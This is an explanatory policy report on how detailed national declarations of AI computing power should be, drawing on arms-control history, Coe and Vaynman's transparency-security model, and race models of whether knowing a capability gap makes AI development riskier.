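# How detailed should declarations of AI computing power be? National totals, capacity bands, delayed figures and site lists

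## What a compute declaration is and how much it can say

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement to another state, or to an international body, of how much computing power ("compute") it has for artificial intelligence. Arms control treaties have long required their members to make similar statements about missiles and warheads, because governments that want to limit a technology, or only to watch a rival's progress in it, need a quantity that both sides can count. A compute declaration may give a single national total or, as some proposals for an AI treaty require, list every large data centre in the country with its address and capacity.

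These declarations are still only proposals, and there is no public sign that the United States or China has agreed to declare its compute. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would notify the other about. After their presidents met again in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

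### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, many done at the same time. The best-known AI chips come from the American company Nvidia. Developers use AI chips for training, which means building a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. They also use them for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

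One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers use fast network connections to link thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single task. A data centre is the facility around the cluster, including its power supply and cooling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, because one data centre can host several clusters and a state could hide an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre. They also count chips in different places as one cluster if a single entity controls them all. Their threshold for a "large-scale" cluster is the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. Counting a country's data centres can therefore give quite a different picture from counting its chips.

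### Why chips are the thing to count

AI development also needs data, algorithms, electricity and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle require declarations about any of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five arguments for focusing on compute. First, advanced AI requires it, and the amount used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Second, large installations are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Third, a government can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, few firms control the supply, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

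Baker and colleagues also choose compute, by ruling out the alternatives. Electrical power has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into the rest of the economy. Stored data and algorithms take up so little space that a search for them would have to be very intrusive. Compute lies between these extremes because it has a large footprint and a fairly narrow purpose.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to looking for data centres. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to find, and that better methods of distributed training, in which separate sites work together on one model, will let many modest facilities do the work of a large one. Their procedure starts by locating the chips at some initial date, either through a state's own report and physical inspections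 or by monitoring the chip factories. Cameras or features on the chips themselves then confirm that the chips stay where they are.

The supply-chain half of this argument is weaker for a state that makes its own chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. When a country makes more of its chips at home, its rivals can count fewer of them at foreign factories and must rely more on what the country declares.

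Before counting anything, the parties have to agree which processors are AI chips and whose chips a state declares. Scher and Thiergart point to US export controls as an existing attempt to define AI chips. Deciding whose chips to declare is complicated because a company may own chips abroad or rent time on someone else's, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting in other jurisdictions as a way around some kinds of verification. Counting chips by territory would produce a different total for the same country than counting them by the owner's nationality.

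### The H100-equivalent

A raw number of chips is a poor measure, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after Nvidia's H100. For each type of chip, they multiply the number of chips by the performance of one chip divided by the performance of an H100, and then add up the results:

total in H100-equivalents = sum over all types of (number of chips × performance per chip ÷ performance of an H100)

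A stock might contain 1 million H100s, 3 million older chips with a third of an H100's performance, and 500,000 newer ones with twice its performance. Each group is equivalent to 1 million H100s, so the 4.5 million chips amount to 3 million H100-equivalents.

"Performance" in the formula can be measured in more than one way. The usual measure is the peak number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists memory and the connections between devices as measurable. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 but has larger and faster memory. By arithmetic alone it counts as one H100-equivalent, yet it is often the better chip for running large models. Two states using different measures could both declare honestly and still disagree about who has more computing power. A treaty would have to specify which measure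 to use and whether chips in a warehouse count.

The unit used to measure computing power can stay the same for decades, but the number of units at which a site must be declared will have to rise. Baker and colleagues avoid defining "large-scale" by today's leading chips because hardware that is industrial now may be sold to consumers later.

### Two invented countries

The options are easier to compare with an invented example in which Country A, the leading power, has more AI capability than Country B, the lagging power. Compute is only one of the things that determine capability, but the example assumes that the two go together. Each country keeps all its chips on its own territory and rents none abroad.

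| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total stock, in H100-equivalents | 8 million | 2 million |
| Number of sites | 200 | 50 |
| Largest site | 1 million | 200,000 |
| Average per site | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Largest site as a share of the total | 12.5% | 10% |

Country A has four times as much compute as Country B. Its largest site has half as much compute as B's total and five times as much as B's largest site. The average site is the same size in both countries, so the totals and the number of sites alone would not show the difference between the largest sites, where the largest training runs are likely to take place.

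### Four separate choices

The designer of a declaration can decide separately how detailed the data are, how old they are, who sees them, and whether they cover ownership or use. Arguments about how "transparent" a declaration should be tend to conflate these choices.

Country B could declare only a capacity band, such as "between 1 and 3 million". A national total, such as "2 million", would be more exact. A site list would give the location and capacity of each of its 50 sites. A registry of individual chips would be more detailed still, and for Country B it could have around 2 million lines. Baker and colleagues consider a registry helpful for verification but not strictly necessary. Location and capacity can also be declared at different levels of detail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board refers to verifying the "coarse or fine" location of compute, and Scher and Thiergart describe chips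 that could attest to their general location and nothing more precise. A state might thus give exact capacities by province, or exact addresses with only a capacity band for each.

The threshold for including a site can matter more than the declaration's format. Baker and colleagues work with a threshold of thousands of chips but suggest that hundreds of thousands might be more practical, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. With a threshold of 300,000 H100-equivalents, Country B's site list would be empty even though it has 2 million H100-equivalents in total, while Country A would still have to list its largest site. A low threshold avoids this but requires many more entries. Scher and Thiergart suspect that even fairly small data centres may need watching, because several sets of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

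Declarations can differ in the age of their figures. A state can declare its exact stock today or its exact stock a year ago. Delay doesn't reduce the detail, since a two-year-old site list still has an entry for every site. Figures also age without a deliberate delay. If the parties exchange current figures once a year, each set is almost a year old by the time the next arrives.

A state may declare its computing power to the public, to its treaty partner alone, or to an international body that keeps the data and reports only whether the state has complied. Nuclear arms control has used the last two. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency does the checking in multilateral arrangements, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other through their own national institutions.

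People probably confuse a declaration's audience with its fineness more often than any other two of its properties. If Country A publishes its total, every government learns that it has 8 million H100-equivalents. If it instead gives a list of all 200 sites to inspectors bound by treaty to secrecy, the declaration is far more detailed, but Country B's planners may learn less from it, provided the inspectors keep the secret.

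The remaining choice is whether declarations cover ownership, use or both. Baker and colleagues would require the owners and users of large clusters to declare both which clusters they own and what they do with them. Their usage declarations would contain model weights, data from training and everyday use, training code, and anything else needed for checking, such as intermediate results of a computation or information on how heavily the hardware was used. National totals, capacity bands and site lists are ownership declarations.

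### Why ownership is the less sensitive subject

Baker and colleagues judge ownership declarations to be less sensitive than usage declarations because facts about data centres are less directly useful to a competitor or an adversary than weights and algorithms. Weights and algorithms are an AI company's core intellectual property, and whoever obtains them gains a direct economic benefit and perhaps, in time, a strategic one.

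Baker and colleagues consider the objection that an adversary could use a declaration of ownership as a list of military targets. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar danger, and that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the risk. The precedent shows that bitter rivals can accept such a risk, but it is weaker evidence of how large the risk is here, since few owners build data centres to survive an attack. Their judgement of sensitivity is also relative to model weights, and information can be much less sensitive than weights but still too sensitive to give a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Baker and colleagues allow for this possibility, and suggest that the confidentiality technology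 they propose for usage data could also protect ownership data.

A verifier has to establish that any declaration is both correct and complete. Suppose Country B declares 60,000 H100-equivalents at a site that holds 100,000. The declaration is incorrect, and an inspector can find the error by visiting the site and counting. If Country B lists 50 sites but has a 51st, the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors could visit the listed sites repeatedly and might still not find the missing one. If Country B declares only a national total, either fault could make the figure 40,000 too low, and the total alone would not show which was responsible.

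Ownership figures do not show what the chips are doing, so an agreement that limits the size of training runs would also need records of use. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Country A's largest site, with 1 million H100-equivalents, has 720 million hours of H100 time available in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 700 million, the remaining 20 million correspond to about 28,000 H100s running continuously all month, enough to count as a large-scale cluster by the standard of Baker and colleagues. An inspector could not calculate that remainder from the usage records without also knowing how many chips the site held.

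## What each side fears from declaring

A rival can learn a good deal from an ownership declaration. Different parts of it create different risks, and a state that refuses to declare its compute may object to only one part.

### Which data could do which harm

Declaring locations carries the most obvious risk. An attacker could use them to pick military targets, cut a site's power or place someone on the staff to steal model weights. An address adds little if the attacker already has satellite pictures of the site, but a declaration may contain more than addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear facilities, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared clusters. A saboteur could use the design plans to find the cooling and power systems. If a data centre is on a military base, inspectors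 may also learn secrets unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart would therefore keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, which they consider highly feasible within one or two years.

A national total shows how far a country is ahead or behind. If Country A believed Country B owned 4 million H100-equivalents and B declared 2 million, A would halve its estimate, which might weaken B's bargaining position in a crisis. If A declared 8 million, it would confirm its lead, and B's government might spend more to catch up.

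Two totals declared a year apart also reveal the rate of growth, which is better evidence of a government's plans than the stock is. If Country B declares 2 million this year and 3 million next year, its rival learns roughly how many chips B can make and import. For a country under export controls, this could be the most sensitive figure. A rise that legal imports and known factories can't explain would point to smuggling or a new factory, and the rival could tighten its controls.

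The size of the largest cluster gives a rough upper limit for the next training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, Country B's largest site could perform

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

Country A's largest site could perform five times as many. This is only a rough estimate, because a developer may use much less than a site's full capacity or link several sites together. If a state had to list a new cluster before switching it on, its rival would also get some warning of when the next large model might arrive.

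### Why the lagging power may prefer secrecy

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency favours the strong. They were writing about nuclear weapons, so applying their argument to AI chips takes some inference. A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies argued in Beijing Review (2012), a Chinese state magazine, that a powerful country deters its opponents by revealing its forces, while a weak country that does so exposes the little it has and becomes more vulnerable. The article cites a classic Chinese novel in which a general with few troops makes an empty fortress look like a trap and the enemy retreats. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues, in *Transparency, Ambiguity, and Prospects for New International Commitments in the Nuclear Realm*, agree that a weaker country has nothing to gain from revealing its weaknesses.

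In *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), the head of the arms control department at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed that China was the most open nuclear power about doctrine, because it had promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first. But he thought China needed some ambiguity about how many weapons it had, because its arsenal was so much smaller than the American one.

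This argument combines two reasons for secrecy, which don't apply equally well to compute. The first is to help weapons survive a first strike. According to Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, China's deterrent depends on denying its opponent confidence that such a strike would destroy every weapon. The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) explains that secrecy about the number and location of missiles made a first strike harder to plan. This reason applies less well to compute, because data centres are much harder to hide than missiles, and a few surviving ones couldn't be used to retaliate. The second reason, also given in The Diplomat article, is that secrecy can make a small arsenal look larger. This applies to compute more readily, since a government that is behind in chips may well want its rival to overestimate its computing power.

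*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a Chinese government white paper, calls for nuclear transparency to be voluntary and to take account of each country's security. It describes openness about intentions and policies as the most useful kind at present. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) notes that the white paper extends China's arms control agenda to AI while embracing transparency selectively. If Beijing treated computing power as it treats warheads, it might state what its AI is for before disclosing how many chips it has.

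The argument can also be convenient. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* observes that Beijing has avoided serious talks by insisting that the countries with the largest arsenals bear the main responsibility for disarmament. Secrecy also has a drawback for the weaker side. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, finds that uncertainty about the growth of China's arsenal has led to worst-case assumptions. In the 2020 interview, the journalist asked Fu about an American claim that China might already have 1,000 warheads. Fu replied that the US Department of Defense had just estimated a number in the low 200s, but he would not confirm either figure. An exact declaration would have ruled out the higher estimate, but it would also have shown how small the arsenal was.

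### What the leading power has to lose

The leading power usually has more technology worth stealing. In 1951 the CIA studied what each superpower would learn if both opened their forces to inspection. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, where its own intelligence was poor. An AI leader might similarly fear exposing how it connects very large clusters, which an inspector could see but a national total would not reveal.

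Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a strong state may also keep its strength secret, because an opponent that knew of it would prepare countermeasures. This qualifies the Chinese argument, because revealing a lead may deter a rival but also help it decide what to build.

Some states are weaker than they appear. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The harm a state suffers from declaring a total therefore depends on the gap between its real strength and its reputation, as well as on its rank. If everyone believed that Country A had 12 million H100-equivalents, declaring 8 million would hurt it too.

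The leading power's public demands for openness don't reliably show what it would accept at home. Coe and Vaynman write in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In 1984, the Defense Department supported unimpeded inspections of government sites under a chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that Washington should not propose what it could not accept.

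### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman built these fears into a formal model of two states that bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence. One of them, the arming state, can build up its forces, and the other, the monitoring state, tries to find out whether it is doing so. In the invented example, Country B could be the arming state, tempted to build more compute than an agreement allows, with Country A monitoring it. Each round of the game has four steps:

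1. The monitoring state offers a division of the disputed good, or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action may be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The arming state chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection ends the game in costly conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides secretly whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Everyone learns of a success at once.
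4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the arming state is open.

Openness also creates a problem, because inspectors may learn where to strike or how strong the other side's forces are, which improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

A deal must first meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement: the chance of detection must be high enough to make secret cheating unattractive. In symbols,

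*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *P*) − *k*

Here *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or arming, *W* is the arming state's value once it has armed, *P* is its value if the deal collapses, and *δ* discounts the next round. The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by what the cheater would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

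To meet a security requirement, the deal must also keep the monitoring state from learning so much that it would rather attack or race than keep its promise. The arming state can always expel the monitors and arm openly. A deal is possible only if peace is valuable enough to leave both states at least as well off as these alternatives would.

Suppose peace is worth 100 points to Countries A and B together, counting all future rounds, and each round of delay reduces a value by 10%. Without a deal, they enter a race that leaves A with 60 points and B with 20. A successful secret build-up would be worth 90 points to B. Each attempt takes 1.8 points from B and has a 20% chance of success. While B is closed, A detects 30% of failed attempts.

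Country A won't accept less than 60. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest share that would keep B from cheating:

(0.2 × 90 − 1.8 ÷ 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 20) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 47.3

The two sides' minimum shares add up to 107.3 points, but only 100 are available, so no deal is possible while B stays closed. Opening up makes cheating riskier and reduces the share B needs, though never below 32, which B could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly. But A's minimum share rises as B reveals more that A can exploit. The table compares a small leak, in which every 10 percentage points of extra detection move 1 point of conflict value from B to A, with a large leak, in which they move 3 points.

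| Chance of detection | Small leak: A's minimum + B's minimum | Large leak: A's minimum + B's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (closed) | 60 + 47.3 = 107.3, no deal | 60 + 47.3 = 107.3, no deal |
| 50% | 62 + 38.7 = 100.7, no deal | 66 + 36 = 102, no deal |
| 70% | 64 + 32.8 = 96.8, deal | 72 + 32 = 104, no deal |
| 90% | 66 + 32 = 98, deal | 78 + 32 = 110, no deal |

A deal becomes possible at about 53% detection if the leak is small, but no level of openness works if the leak is large. In that case, detection would have to reach 62% to deter B from cheating secretly, but above 57% A would learn too much for B to be safe.

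Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness leaked nothing useful, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and detection would never need to be certain. Their appendix extends the model to two states that both arm and monitor each other. There, a severe trade-off between openness and security for either state is enough to prevent a deal, so an arrangement that protected only the lagging power's secrets could still fail because it exposed the leader's.

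The appendix also shows that, when there is no deal in the model, the monitoring state already knows the other will arm, so the arming state gains nothing by hiding this. It stays closed to protect its position in a conflict. By the same reasoning, a government's refusal to declare its compute would be weak evidence of a secret stockpile.

### The evidence from three periods

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly a rival can misread such a refusal. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear for the regime. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents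 overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of inspections to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on air forces would have required the inspections that Britain and others refused. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but its chips, like aircraft factories, can serve civilian and military purposes.

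During the Cold War, better satellites made some agreements possible without inspections. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when neither superpower really wanted inspectors at its own plants. By 1972 each could count the other's missile silos from space, and the SALT I agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles themselves.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections. American inspectors at the gate of one Soviet factory used an X-ray device to see the size of a missile's second stage without opening the canister, which let them tell banned SS-20s from permitted SS-25s.

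The Soviet government had also changed its mind about what it needed to hide. In a 1986 debate on inspecting forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders outvoted him. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, take this shift as a sign that states can change how much secrecy they think they need. Some objections to declaring compute may likewise do more to protect officials or companies from embarrassment than to protect the country.

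The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That figure covers all the spending in races where Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off at least some of the time, not just the spending that the trade-off caused. They conclude only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial part of the failures to control arms. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves argue over verification because the trade-off rules out the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the hawks. That is plausible for the Cold War, but the two explanations are hard to separate using historical cases.

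### Would coarser data escape the trade-off?

A coarser declaration usually reduces both the leak and the chance of detection. This can still be worthwhile. In the small-leak case above, Country B could leave out enough detail to lower the chance of detection from 90% to 70%, expose less of itself, and still keep the deal. In the large-leak case, lowering it from 90% to 50% would cut the value leaked from 18 points to 6, but there would still be no deal.

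A designer can avoid the trade-off by leaving out details that are dangerous to reveal but contribute little to verification. The X-ray device at the Soviet factory measured only the feature that distinguished a banned missile. Similarly, an inspector counting chips needs the building's location but not a plan of its cooling system. Another option is to give the details to a third party that reports only violations. In principle this provides both transparency and security, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the third party's impartiality or fear that its adversary will infiltrate the organization, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

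Coarser data also ease only some fears. A national total hides where each site is. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, favoured this approach in the 1970s, when it declared troop totals but refused to break them down. But a total reveals Country B's lag as clearly as a site list would, since the list's entries add up to the same total. A government that mainly fears sabotage may be satisfied with a total, while one that mainly fears looking weak would get more protection from a wide capacity band or a list that only trusted inspectors can read.

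### When rivals accept intrusive verification

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements signed by states since 1713. Some provide for extensive inspections and others for little more than self-reporting. Vaynman explains much of this variation by political upheaval in a state, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, which makes a rival less sure of its earlier judgement about whether that state would cheat.

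The effect depends on what the rivals previously believed about each other. States that already trusted each other to show restraint may have managed without a formal agreement. When they become less certain, they "hedge" by signing one with light monitoring, which is a small burden. States that expected each other to cheat would normally sign nothing. Uncertainty gives them a reason to risk cooperating, but only with intensive monitoring in case their old suspicions were right. Vaynman calls this "risking", and her main example is the INF Treaty. By 1987 Washington was unsure what the new Soviet leaders intended, and Moscow was trying to interpret Reagan's declining popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal.

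A modest declaration may not be the easiest one for the United States and China to accept. A bare national total resembles the self-reporting that Vaynman associates with hedging, which suits states that already expect restraint from each other. On her account, two governments that expect cheating would be more likely either to sign an agreement with much stronger verification or to sign no agreement at all.

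## Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer or more dangerous

Declared totals show rivals roughly how far ahead or behind they are. Hiding the totals would make sense if governments took more risks when they knew the gap. Since 2013, researchers have studied this question with mathematical models of a race to build a powerful but dangerous technology. The models deal with the capability gap, which is the difference in what the rivals' AI can do, rather than the gap in compute.

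### The argument for ignorance

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

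A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the "enmity" between the teams. If *η* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

- With no information, even about themselves, both teams choose *µ* ÷ 2*η*.
- With private information, a team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *x* ÷ (1 + *η*).
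- With public information, both teams know the gap Δ between them, and the leader chooses Δ ÷ *η*.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. In the public case, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake it by skimping. A small gap therefore leaves little room for safety. Two sets of values give quite different rankings:

| Information | Risk of disaster if *η* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Risk of disaster if *η* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
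|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Private | 33% | 78% |
| Public | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. But under their own formulas, public information is safer than private when enmity and *µ* are both low, as in the last column. Total ignorance is the safest case, but a government usually has some idea of its own capability, even if a treaty lets it hide this from others, so the useful comparison for a declaration is between private and public information.

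### Adding luck to the race

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one, since a weaker research team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. State *i* has capability *x*, chooses safety *s*, and has a performance of *k* = *x* − *s*. Its chance of beating state *j* is

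P(*i* wins) = e^(*mk*ᵢ) ÷ (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and about 88% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Each state chooses its safety to maximise

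*s*ᵢ × P(*i* wins) + (1 − *η*) × *s*ⱼ × P(*j* wins)

When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same level of safety. When each state knows only its own capability, a more capable state is more careful, because it expects to win even if it gives up some performance. When both states know both capabilities, the gap between them determines how careful each state is.

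Disclosure can therefore raise or lower the risk. Suppose that in a perfectly decisive race *η* is 0.9, and a state with a capability of 1.2 doesn't know its rival's. It chooses a safety level of 1.2 ÷ 1.9, or 0.63, so if it wins there is a 37% risk of disaster. If it then learns that its rival's capability is only 0.2, it can take every precaution and still win, and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that its rival is also at 1.2, both states abandon safety altogether and disaster is certain.

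Which effect is stronger on average depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with *η* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44. Private information was riskier when *m* was below about 6, and public information was riskier above that. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Solving their equations for states that know the gap shows why decisiveness matters so much:

| Known capability gap | Risk of disaster at *m* = 3 | Risk of disaster at *m* = 10 |
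|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 9% |

In a close race where luck matters, cutting corners on safety raises the danger more than it raises the chance of winning. Once the gap between the racers is large, how much luck matters makes almost no difference to the risk.

Openness may add little risk even in a very decisive race. With *η* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public.

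These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this raises the risk under all three kinds of information. This case is probably more realistic for AI, since a laggard can also train and deploy dangerous models.

### Is the AI race decisive?

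Nobody can measure *m* directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident the competitors are about the path to success. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one.

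For AI, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager leaned towards recommending openness, at least while progress was uncertain. They cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at all job tasks by 2060. Expected timelines have since shortened a great deal. In one scenario now in use, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI progressing at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. Governments that believe forecasts like this may think a small lead will decide the race, which is when disclosure is most dangerous. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

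The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. An honest Soviet declaration might have prevented some of this build-up. But knowing about a gap can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957, the United States saw that a close rival had overtaken it and made its delayed satellite programme a priority.

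Emery-Xu and colleagues add two calmer cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a regional race, and most countries that are far behind have openly accepted that position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four selected cases can't test the model, and the treaty case has other explanations, such as the treaty's offer of civilian technology and the threat of retaliation against countries that build a bomb.

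### When a known gap provokes the laggard

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wide gap is reassuring because the laggard has little hope of winning. In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show that a wide gap is not always reassuring when states can wait and learn. In their model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge and may advance one level per period. A state can deploy the best technology it understands, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. Both states always know each other's level.

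A state that deploys the most advanced technology it understands runs a higher risk of disaster than one that could deploy something more advanced but holds back. In one illustration, the risks are 11% and 1% per attempt, respectively, so a laggard that catches up can match its earlier performance much more safely. If the laggard would hate to lose and its inferior technology is likely to win, it deploys without waiting to catch up, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If either condition fails, it holds back, and a tie is more dangerous.

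Stafford and colleagues call the dangerous competitor a "frustrated but capable" laggard. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a frontrunner strong enough to pause and a laggard tempted to cut corners.

People in a laboratory seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more right away, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. This is evidence against the idea that laggards relax once they know their position, but it is limited. The result came from an exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster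 could harm both sides.

### What Countries A and B would learn

The models measure capability on an abstract scale, so applying them to two national totals requires a conversion. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.25 to a country's capability. Country A's 8 million H100-equivalents are two doublings above Country B's 2 million, which makes the gap 0.5. In a decisive race with *m* = 10 and *η* = 0.9, the risk of disaster then depends on what each government believes:

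| Beliefs about the gap | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Both know that it is 0.5 | 53% |
| A wrongly believes that B is level, and B knows the truth | 78% |
| B wrongly believes that it is level, and A knows the truth | 49% |
| Both wrongly believe that the gap is 1.0 | 75% |

In the second row, Country B has bluffed successfully, as Khrushchev did. Country A cuts its safety level from 0.53 to 0.22 to beat a rival it overestimates. In this model, the bluff lowers B's own expected payoff from about 0.08 to 0.02. The model leaves out bargaining and deterrence, where a bluff may still help.

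In the last row, an overconfident Country A takes nearly every precaution, which allows a reckless Country B to overtake it. Overestimating the lead is therefore almost as dangerous as overestimating the rival. Hiding the gap from B alone is slightly helpful here, so disclosure helps mainly by giving the leader an accurate picture of the laggard.

The risk depends as much on how compute converts into capability as on what each side believes. If each doubling of compute added 0.5 to capability instead, the gap would be 1.0, and the risk would be only 9% when both sides knew the gap. Country B could also have better algorithms, leaving the capability gap close to zero despite the fourfold difference in chips. Country A would then be overconfident if it treated the compute totals as a measure of capability.

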